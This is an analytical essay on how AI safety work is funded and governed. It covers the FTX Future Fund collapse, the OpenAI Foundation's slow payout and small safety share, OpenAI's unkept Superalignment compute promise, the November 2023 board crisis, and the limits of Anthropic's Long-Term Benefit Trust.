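Sam Bankman-Fried planned to accumulate as much money as possible and give it away, an approach that effective altruists call earning to give. By 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made him one of the richest people in the world. Early that year he set up the FTX Future Fund to protect humanity's long-term future, and the fund planned to give away at least $100 million before the year ended.

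FTX collapsed in November 2022. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, described Bankman-Fried as a major donor to AI safety. 80,000 Hours had presented him on its website as a good example of earning to give, and later wrote that it deeply regretted doing so.

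This fund lost its unspent money because its assets were really a claim on one man's company. It wasn't hoarding or being cautious, and it evidently believed there were plenty of good projects, so the usual explanations for unspent money don't apply.

Spending even faster would have let the fund do more for AI safety, but at other people's expense. A researcher who received a grant in May 2022 could do work that would have gone unfunded if the same grant had been due in December. But a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, and money given away more quickly would still have come from a fortune built partly on their losses. The company's bankruptcy administrators tried to recover some of what charities had already received.

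FTX shows that *a*, the harm done by accumulating, can be large while someone is still making the money. A person who believes that each extra billion will help save the world has an unusually good excuse for taking risks with other people's savings. People dispute whether Bankman-Fried reasoned this way, but a donor's good intentions don't make their business safe.

The grantees faced the problem of depending on donors. Suppose two safety groups each spend $2 million a year. One gets 80% of its income from a single donor, and the other gets 25% from each of four. If the first group's main donor fails, it loses $1.6 million a year and has to lay off most of its staff, while the second group would lose $500,000 from the failure of one donor and could probably get through the year on a modest reserve. The second group is much safer only if its donors' fortunes are independent, since four donors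 who all made their money in cryptocurrency could have failed together in 2022.

A reserve can't protect a charity from a company's collapse if the reserve is itself a stake in that company. Selling an asset and spending the proceeds are separate decisions, although charities often discuss them as if they were one. A fund that isn't ready to make grants can still exchange its stake in one company for a broad mix of investments. It gives up the chance that the stake will multiply in value, but it no longer risks losing everything in a week if the company fails.

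AI safety funding now depends similarly on AI companies, through the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away. A crash in AI shares would shrink both fortunes at once. The argument for holding these shares is better than the one for relying on FTX was, because their price should rise when investors expect rapid progress in AI, which is when safety work is likely to be most urgent. But the argument works only if the holders sell and spend while the price is high, when keeping the shares will look most attractive.

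## Rules and promises to spend: payout floors, closing dates and safety budgets

A charity that holds AI shares has to sell them while they are doing well, which few managers find easy. Lawmakers and donors have tried to limit managers' discretion by requiring a minimum payout each year or setting a date by which the fund must be spent. Frontier labs have made similar promises about computing power for safety work.

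### The 5% floor

In 1969 Congress replaced its vague ban on "unreasonable" saving by private foundations with a minimum payout. At first, a foundation had to pay out all its investment income or a set percentage of its assets, whichever was greater. A 1981 change removed the income requirement, and foundations now have to pay out 5% of their assets.

A foundation starts with the average value over the year of the assets it doesn't use directly for charity, so its shares count and its offices don't. It leaves out 1.5% as working cash, takes 5% of the rest, and subtracts the 1.39% federal tax on its investment income. If it has $100 million in shares and earns $7 million on them, it must pay out

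0.05 × ($100 million − $1.5 million) − 0.0139 × $7 million = $4.83 million.

It has until the end of the following year to do so. After that it owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, which rises to 100% if it still doesn't make up the shortfall. Spending above the minimum counts toward the next five years.

Foundations can give away less than the floor, because the reasonable cost of running a grant program also counts toward it. A foundation that spends $800,000 on staff and offices for its grants needs to give away only about $4 million. A foundation can also meet the rule while its fund grows. If the fund earns 7% and pays out 5% a year, it grows by about 1.65% a year and is 39% larger after 20 years.

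Critics say that foundations treat the legal minimum payout as a maximum. *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (Akash Deep and Peter Frumkin, 2001) found that large foundations kept their payouts close to the 5% minimum even when their investments earned much more. But a foundation that wants to last forever and expects to earn about 5% after inflation would choose a similar rate without any law. The rule probably matters most for foundations that would otherwise pay out very little, such as one whose wealth is in a family company that pays small dividends. We can't tell from the clustering around 5% how many such foundations there are.

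Some boards pay out well above the minimum. In 2020 the Ford Foundation decided to pay out more than 10% a year for two years because of the pandemic. It sold $1 billion of bonds to raise the money without shrinking its endowment. Interest rates were very low, so borrowing may have been the cheapest option, but a foundation that planned to close one day would have had less reason to protect its endowment.

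The 5% rule also lets the money go to any charitable purpose. A foundation set up to reduce AI risk could meet the requirement with grants to art museums if its charter allowed them.

### How the OpenAI Foundation escapes the rule

Because the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, it doesn't have to pay out 5%. An organization can qualify as a public charity by getting at least a third of its support from the public or the government over five years. OpenAI's nonprofit reported 86.75% in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, based on $7.7 million in donations and $1.2 million in interest and similar income.

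The calculation leaves out gains from selling shares and any rise in the value of shares the charity keeps. A charity can therefore hold a stake worth more than $100 billion and still count as publicly supported because of a few million dollars in donations. Dividends would count, so if OpenAI paid the Foundation $1 billion in dividends over five years, the Foundation would need about $500 million in public donations to stay at one third. A charity that falls below one third can sometimes still qualify with as little as 10%.

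If the Foundation lost this status, it would be subject to the payout rule and might also have to sell part of its 26% stake, because a private foundation generally can't legally own more than 20% of a company.

The Foundation's giving looks very different before and after the restructuring.

| Year | Grants | Assets at year's end | Grants as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.6 million | $22.7 million | 12% |
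| 2024 | $7.6 million | $14.7 million | 52% |
| 2025 | About $41 million | About $167 billion | 0.025% |
| 2026, eight months to early December | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | Not yet reported | 0.6% of the 2025 figure, if it pays everything approved |

The nonprofit once spent more than it did in 2023 and 2024. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. OpenAI had moved its operations into the new for-profit company, so the drop isn't evidence of hoarding.

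A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year, but the law counts an asset only for the days a foundation has held it. If we treat the stake as new in late October 2025, the requirement for that year would have been roughly $1.5 billion, due by the end of 2026. The Foundation has paid out several hundred million dollars, so it is behind a private foundation in the same position, though by much less than the annual figures suggest. The full $8.4 billion or more would be due by the end of 2027. If the Foundation is still giving away $1 billion a year by then, being new will no longer explain the shortfall.

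### The dispute over the pace

The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, calling the first grants after the restructuring "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources.

In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The Foundation has kept to that schedule so far, though grants are easier to approve than to pay out. It still has not set a date for spending the $25 billion it has promised for disease research and AI resilience. If it spent about $1.5 billion a year, all of it on those two fields, it would fulfill that promise in the early 2040s.

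The Foundation has several reasons for starting slowly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, neither of which is cash. OpenAI is a private company, so the Foundation can't sell its shares on a stock exchange. The Foundation also had almost no grant-making staff, and Taylor was still looking for an executive director when he announced the $1 billion.

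*$1 billion is not enough* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that the Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars a year whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing quickly, the Foundation can give away a lot and still get richer. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, everyone will become so much richer that charity will matter less, so the money is more useful before then. If the company's value is about to collapse, the Foundation should sell its shares while the price is high.

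A commenter, Michael Townsend, objected to the first of these arguments. If the stake is going to grow a hundredfold in six years, most grantees would rather have $10,000 then than $100 now. Suppose the Foundation starts with $150 billion and the stake doubles every year. If it gives away $20 billion at the start of each year, it has about $7.1 trillion after six years, compared with $9.6 trillion if it gives nothing. The $120 billion of early grants therefore reduces the final total by $2.5 trillion. But the reply in the thread was that a charity that struggles to spend $20 billion well will struggle far more with trillions. This is Trammell's point about diminishing returns, and it is persuasive at that scale.

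Growth may also be slowing. The March post described OpenAI's revenue as tripling every year. EconoTimes reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Two months is a short period, but a board counting on its shares to double has less reason for confidence than it had in the spring.

Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, defended the Foundation's pace, arguing that $1 billion is fast for a new organization. Coefficient Giving, one of the most experienced large funders, directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first exceeded $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Häberli suggested that the Foundation publicly promise to reach 5% of assets by 2028. Davidmanheim answered that 2026 was the Foundation's second year, and that it could give through established funders such as GiveWell or the Gates Foundation while it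 hired its own staff.

Giving through other funders would solve the staffing problem, but GiveWell mostly recommends health charities in poor countries, which save lives but don't lower the risk from AI. The post responded that OpenAI itself should pay for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, so the Foundation needn't save for it. This part of the argument is weak because OpenAI has little reason to fund researchers who might find that its models are unsafe. A separate charity could pay for that outside testing.

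The shares are also easier to sell than the defense implies. OpenAI has arranged sales of its employees' shares for years, and Inside Philanthropy reports that the company filed confidentially in June to go public but had not settled on a date. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint the company's directors even if it sold many of its shares. A very large sale could push the price down, as may have happened when the Future of Life Institute sold its cryptocurrency, but selling 5% of the stake a year would mean selling only about 1.3% of the company.

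Häberli also asked whether the board expects AGI soon. Altman does, but the other directors' views are less clear. Trammell's rule of thumb supports the current pace only if the yearly risk of losing the use of the money is about 1%. Anyone who thinks AGI could arrive within five years should put that risk much higher.

### How much of the money goes to safety

In 2024, when the nonprofit was small, it gave away $7.6 million, most of it for safety. It gave $4.9 million to university teams and a nonprofit lab for alignment research, $1 million to an AI Safety Fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, together about 82% of the total.

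In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups through its People-First AI Fund. At most about $1 million of its grants that year went to everything else, including safety. Its safety grants therefore probably fell by more than 80% in the year it became the richest charity in the country. The earlier safety grants came from a single research program and may just have run out, but nothing of similar size replaced them that year.

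The announcements for 2026 show a wider range of causes.

| Program | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research on jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million |
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| Community groups | $59.5 million |
| City services, jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million |

These add up to about $590 million, so roughly 40% of the $1 billion went to grants that don't appear in the table. AI resilience is the program closest to AI safety. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba heads it and divides it into biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. With an even split of the program's $130 million, model safety would receive about $33 million, or 0.02% of the Foundation's assets, though the true share could be larger or smaller.

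The OpenAI Foundation may not have been ready to spend much more on model safety. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, it advertised for the program's "founding grantmaker". It has since added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board, which suggests that safety grants could grow. But none of the ten latest headlines on its news page in October announced a model safety grant.

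Whether 2026 was a good year for safety also depends on what counts as safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba explained that OpenAI's early team thought benefiting society depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the Foundation now sees alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". Business Today (2026) quoted Altman as wanting to change how people think about safety "to include a resilience-style approach".

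There are good reasons for the broader view. Someone could use a perfectly obedient model to help make a pathogen, and better air cleaning in buildings would limit the harm, so it is direct safety work by any sensible definition. Research on how chatbots affect teenagers is worthwhile too, but it does little to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI. If the Foundation reports only a total for resilience, nobody will be able to tell which kind of work it funded.

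### Closing dates

A closing date, unlike the 5% floor, eventually forces a fund to spend everything. If a fund earns 5% a year and has to be empty in 20 years, it can spend about 8% of its starting value every year. That same amount is about 13% of the remaining balance with ten years left, and 23% with five. Managers can still put off spending, but each year of delay leaves more to spend in each remaining year, and outsiders can see this in advance.

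The Atlantic Philanthropies made its last grants in 2016 and then closed. Its managers carried out a plan that ended their own jobs, which counts against a strict reading of Michels. But its founder, Feeney, was alive and wanted the money spent, and a board without such a donor might have found reasons to continue.

Some of Atlantic's last big grants, worth more than $600 million, set up fellowship programs that other institutions would run for years. Atlantic had emptied its accounts by the deadline, but the recipients had not yet spent all of the money. A foundation can always meet a closing date by giving money to others to spend later, which is reasonable if the recipients are independent and have definite plans.

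The Gates Foundation originally planned to close several decades after its founders' deaths. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead close at the end of 2045, after spending about $200 billion over 20 years. Outsiders should hope to see occasional changes like this one, which brought the spending forward. Gates could change the date again, but he would have to explain why because he announced it so publicly.

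When Warren Buffett began giving shares to the Gates Foundation in 2006, he required it, after a short preparation period, to spend the full value of each year's gift in addition to 5% of its other assets. The foundation therefore couldn't use his money to build up its endowment. A donor of AI shares could set the same condition, and the charity's managers would then no longer decide when to spend the gift.

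Closing dates that suit a health charity may be too late for AI safety. If AGI has even odds of arriving by 2040, a safety fund that spent evenly until 2045 would have an even chance of still holding at least about a quarter of its money when AGI arrived. If AGI came at the end of 2027, nearly 90% would be left. A calendar date is cruder than a promise to spend everything "before AGI arrives", but it is much easier to check. People disagree about what AGI is, so a board that wanted to keep the money could always say that it hadn't arrived yet.

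### Pledges and donor-advised funds

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the company's value after its first day of trading, a 1% stake was worth about $17.5 billion, so a founder with 1% would be pledging $14 billion. If most of this money went to AI safety, it would greatly increase the field's funding. But the pledge doesn't specify when the founders will give or to which causes.

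In a similar promise, the Giving Pledge, signers have since 2010 committed to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Most of them are billionaires. The pledge is not legally binding, and because gifts in wills count, nobody can break it while they are alive. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank critical of billionaire philanthropy, reviewed the results in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Among the original American signers who were still living, it found only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had already given enough to fulfill the pledge. Many of the others had become richer faster than they gave money away.

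Yearly pledges are easier to check. Giving What We Can's members promise to give every year, so the organization knows that only about 30% still recorded donations after five years. If a founder promised to give away a tenth of the pledged shares each year, the public would know within two years whether the pledge was working.

Most of the giving the Institute counted went to private foundations, so the donors had met part of their pledge before the money reached a working charity. Donor-advised funds can add another step. A donor who puts shares into such a fund gets the tax deduction immediately and can't take the shares back, but may wait years before recommending a grant. The sponsor holding the account is a public charity, so the 5% rule doesn't apply.

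Sponsors reply that these funds pay out much faster than foundations. In 2023, American donor-advised funds held about $250 billion and made about $55 billion in grants. But the average payout rate can be high even when many accounts give nothing. If ten accounts hold $1 million each and two give everything away, the overall rate is 20%, although the other eight are untouched. Transfers from one donor-advised fund to another can also count as grants.

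The protection that Savoie saw in donor-advised funds also weakens one of the best reasons to spend soon, which is the risk that the money will be diverted. Spending now came out ahead in the earlier calculation, which assumed a 15% chance of diversion each year. If a donor-advised fund reduces that chance to 1% and earns 7% a year, waiting is better even if each dollar achieves up to 5.6% less every year.

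Donors and foundations can satisfy all of these rules without anyone doing safety work. Suppose a lab founder gives $1 billion in shares to a family foundation, which counts toward the pledge. The foundation puts $50 million of that into a donor-advised fund, which meets the 5% requirement, and the fund invests it. The founder and the foundation have each reported a large charitable gift, but no researcher has received anything. Lightcone's $10 million grant in 2022 may have been a small example. To find out how much money has been converted into safety work, an outsider has to follow it until it reaches someone who does the work.

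### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Few labs have made such a specific promise about safety resources.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

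OpenAI hadn't explained whether the team would have a fifth of the machines from the start or receive them gradually, so it might answer that the four years weren't over. But the team no longer exists, so it can't receive the rest. The sources may have had grievances against OpenAI, though Leike's public statement matches their account.

The nonprofit gave $4.9 million to universities and other researchers in 2024 and labeled the money "Superalignment Research Grants" on its tax return, although OpenAI closed the Superalignment team that same year.

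Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only 20% of what OpenAI had already secured. Suppose that was 100,000 chips, so the team would get 20,000. If OpenAI then doubled its chips every year, it would have 800,000 after three years, and the team's share would be 2.5%. OpenAI didn't promise 20% of its total computing power as that total grew, which would have cost far more.

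### Measuring safety's share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI papers were about safety.

A third would be an enormous increase. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, including policy and other nontechnical work. If a single lab had a research budget of $15 billion, a third would be $5 billion, or about $4.5 million for each of those people. Much of that could pay for computing power, which safety researchers say they lack. But a lab that had to spend it all next year would probably raise salaries, hire people from other safety groups, or start calling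 some of its existing work safety research.

Nobody can say with confidence how much the labs now spend on safety. Amodei's "substantial fraction" could mean 5% or 40%. Anthropic has said how many employees it moved to alignment and related projects in November 2026, but not how many people were already working on them. Figures for computing power are even scarcer.

Papers are easier to count but still hard to classify. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that leading AI conferences accepted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" in 2024, 29% more than the year before. That category includes fairness, privacy and transparency, so it covers papers on topics like biased hiring software, which may have nothing to do with the loss of control that Bengio and Hinton fear. Companies also keep some safety work private, sometimes for good reasons, so a lab could publish fewer safety papers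 even as it does more safety work.

A lab can meet almost any target by changing what counts toward it. For example, if a new rule required a third of a lab's 1,000 technical staff to work on safety, the lab could comply by broadening its definition of safety work.

| What the lab counts as safety | Staff added | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Studying deception and loss of control | 60 | 6% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 120 | 18% |
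| Protecting its servers and models from thieves | 80 | 26% |
| Catching fraud and spam by its customers | 80 | 34% |

The lab has met its target without anyone changing jobs. Every line of the safety budget is defensible, since stolen models are dangerous and people do use AI for fraud. But the lab would have needed most of these employees anyway to sell its products, so the rule has achieved very little. A quota for computing power has the same weakness, since a lab could describe training its next model as preparation for studying that model's dangers.

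OpenAI's 2023 promise named a team, so the company couldn't easily have met it by relabelling other work, such as spam filters, as safety research. But a company can close a team at any time, and then nobody is left to enforce the promise. A broad quota still applies after any reorganization, but the lab can decide what counts toward it.

A more useful rule would require labs to publish each research group's staff and computing power every year, using the same group descriptions each time. Readers could then add up the groups they count as safety work, whether they care only about loss of control or take a broader view. A lab might still exaggerate, but it would have to do so in the same way every year, and it would find it much harder to report an increase without moving people or machines.

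## Who can overrule the pursuit of growth

Even if a lab published its safety spending every year, someone would need the power to object when the figure fell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given such powers to mission guardians, people or bodies who can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' interests. To judge such a power, an outsider needs to know who holds it, what allows them to use it, who can remove them and who can take them to court. It also helps to know whether the power has ever worked. The main test so far came at OpenAI in 2023.

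### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They also controlled the for-profit company, apparently with no duty except to the mission (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Microsoft owned 49% of that company but had no seat on the board. It was also unlikely to get help from a court, because usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over the board's duties, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains.

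On a video call at noon, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Microsoft heard the news moments before the public did.

No court or regulator reversed the board's decision to remove Altman. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed for his return. One manager told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die, and a director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

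The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, many of whom held shares, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, signed it too. The board gave in on 22 November. D'Angelo was the only director to keep a seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Destroying a company for the sake of safety works only if the danger disappears with it. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to end the organization, but most of its researchers would then have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, where no safety-focused board could have stopped them. The directors' threat might have been more credible if the researchers had had nowhere else to go.

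The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because the board complained about Altman's honesty, not about a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter cite reports that some directors thought he was selling products too hastily, but they acknowledge that the directors may just have disliked him. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review later found a breakdown in trust. Staff who had seen no evidence of danger had little reason to side with the board. If the directors had published tests showing that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, perhaps 300 people would have signed the letter instead of 700, and the board might have survived, but no board has tried this.

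### What the OpenAI Foundation controls now

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, but it also holds a special class of stock that gives it a majority of the votes for directors. It would keep those votes even if it had only one such share left. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them.

The other shareholders can oppose the Foundation only by removing directors. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can together remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the new structure began, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and other investors and staff owned 47%. If votes follow shares, Microsoft has about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation, so the others can't reach two-thirds without it. Even if shareholders did remove directors, the Foundation could choose their replacements.

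Alexandra Andhov claims that the Foundation has no direct control over the business, which is right only in the narrow sense that the Foundation now acts through directors it appoints. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit company themselves. Fried and Reiter describe the Foundation's powers as extensive, and the company's charter supports that description.

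The Foundation can also veto certain large deals and changes to the company's stated public benefit. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release without waiting for a particular test result, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Under the conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, safety and security issues include everything the committee does or decides, so the company would find it hard to argue that the committee had exceeded its authority.

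The weak point is the overlap between the two boards, though the attorneys general required that the safety committee's chair not sit on the company's board. If the committee blocks a model that the company's board wants to release, the board can't overrule it. But the company's directors also make up a majority of the Foundation's board, where they could presumably replace most of the committee's members. The attorneys general also required most of the company's directors to be independent, though the company's own board judges who qualifies.

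Hardly anyone else could sue the directors. While OpenAI remains a private company, a shareholder needs at least 2% of it to sue over how the directors balance profit against other interests. A 2% stake was worth $10 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. The directors would win such a suit if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and had chosen something that at least one person of sound judgment might approve. Members of the public can't sue over the mission. The law therefore strongly protects OpenAI's directors if they put safety ahead of profit, but gives outsiders very few ways to make them do so.

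The attorneys general are the main exception. They had strong leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed their approval to restructure and investors were waiting. If OpenAI now broke a condition of that approval, the attorneys general would have to notice, start a case and pay for it while the company carried on. Fried and Reiter doubt these officials have the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the conditions well.

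### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts from how an ordinary company's directors answer to its shareholders. Shareholders elect them and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation weakens the threat of lawsuits, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust changes who elects most of the directors, but neither changes how the company pays them.

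The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first group in 2023, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors for one-year terms after consulting the company. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the chair, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. The trust holds a single share, which carries no right to profits but elects four of the company's seven directors. Trustees can't decide how Anthropic trains or sells its models. The company's filing rules out any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

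The trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, which includes profit. OpenAI's directors must ignore investors when they decide questions of safety, but Anthropic's trustees and directors never have to. They are allowed to put the mission ahead of investors, but they may also favor investors in every decision.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* who can hold the trustees to account. The company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this is odd for a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Stockholders might sue a trustee who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue one who let the company take a profitable risk.

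A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe" and explain that the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the possibility that this leaves the trust with no real power. That depends mostly on the size of the majority, which Anthropic had not published when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. The seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company. If ending the trust took 95% of the shares, the founders could block it alone, but if it took 60%, they would need the holders of roughly another 30% to join them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private.

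Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". They don't expect investors to use it when humanity is plainly in danger, and they think it will mainly discourage trustees from behaving unreasonably. But the danger may be plain only to the few people who have seen an unreleased model's test results. Investors can also influence the trustees without using the switch. If trustees avoid appointing anyone investors might dislike, the public will see only uncontroversial appointments.

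### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, reports that a company owned by the seven founders received a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The public can never have more than 49.9% of that vote, however many shares it buys. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the founders use their 50.1%.

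If the founders can't reach a majority, the special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Nobody can take the share from the founders, but it disappears once the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

This protects Anthropic from the takeover that Hart and Zingales described, because a bidder who bought every public share would still be outvoted. It also means the founders can't blame shareholder votes if the company puts growth first. But the founders have interests of their own. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $25 billion after the first day of trading, and would still have about $5 billion after giving away the promised 80%. Some of them also manage the company, so part of what they oversee is their own work.

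The trust's majority on the board is weakened by limits on its control over one of its four seats. According to 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report, if the trust names a new person to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the question to a vote of the employees.

| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust, on its own |
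| 1 | The trust, unless the board's committee objects and employees vote against its choice |
| 3 | The founders, through their special share |

The director in the special seat could decide a dispute between the trust and the founders. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way, whereas Anthropic's now have a formal vote on at least one question. They might use it to protect a cautious director, or they might side with founders they admire, as most of OpenAI's staff did.

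The founders may also now be able to stop outside investors from ending the trust. That depends on whether their 50.1% counts toward the majority needed to change it.

The trust has also been slow to use its powers. Jay Kreps, a director it had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and the board still had an empty seat in late October. The trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors, and loops reports that the chief executive could break a tie. For about five months, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to. Finding a good director, especially one with no conflicts of interest, takes time, but a trust preparing to oppose the company's managers would probably have filled the seat faster.

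Outsiders have even had trouble working out whom the trust appointed. In April, according to Fried and Reiter, the directors it had appointed included Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president. By October, loops had listed her among the directors elected by common stockholders and inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Chris Liddell, a former finance chief at Microsoft. The trust would be a weaker check if it had given one of its board seats to a senior manager.

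### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians might also do too much, and their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it kept control of finances and operations but agreed to leave the social mission to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever fought in court. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

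In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had therefore harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they intended. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and some of the researchers who were thought to care most about safety later left to start competing companies.

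Guardians of the mission who answer to nobody may mistake their own opinions for it. A guardian who is sincere but wrong about a model could delay useful safety research or drive customers to a less careful rival.

But two cases can't show how often this happens, and the cause is uncertain in both. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI until May 2024 and might have left even if the board had not dismissed Altman. Share prices move for many reasons, so the Israeli dispute may explain only part of Unilever's losses. Fried was also an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

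An equally plausible reading is that both groups of guardians had too little power. Each could start a fight but didn't control what it needed to win, since Unilever still controlled the ice cream business and OpenAI's researchers could take their skills elsewhere. Even the Ben & Jerry's directors' protection from removal proved limited. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, and the new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. The ousted directors are challenging these changes in court.

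Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's current guardians to repeat the events of 2023 soon. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and its engineers could still leave. If the company does well, the Foundation's directors also have more money to give to causes they favor.

That last incentive makes Fried and Reiter's comparison with Hershey more relevant to OpenAI than they suggest. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker to support a school, and it rarely has a serious conflict with Hershey's other investors because they all want profits. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI is different because its nonprofit is supposed to put humanity ahead of profit. But if the nonprofit is mainly a grantmaking organization, as Bret Taylor testified, its directors will also want profits and have little reason to block a profitable model.

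### Renegotiating the rules

Founders can write strong safeguards and later trade them away. According to Fried and Reiter's summary of his work, Gad Weiss identifies several parties with enough leverage to weaken a startup's commitment to safety. Venture investors pay in stages, so they can ask for changes before each new payment. Technology companies can use their influence over a startup in the same way. An indispensable founder can resist limits on what they want to do.

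OpenAI has dealt with all three. Microsoft and Altman had such leverage in November 2023. Later, the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company, and OpenAI gave up the cap. Weiss's argument suggests that a safeguard is most vulnerable just before a company needs more money, and frontier labs often need more.

Anthropic's public offering may have reduced this risk. People who buy shares on a stock exchange can't negotiate special terms individually, and Anthropic can sell more shares without weakening the founders' vote. But it still has to buy an enormous amount of computing power, and its suppliers can negotiate such terms. The founders can also use their majority to support changes that suit the company they run.

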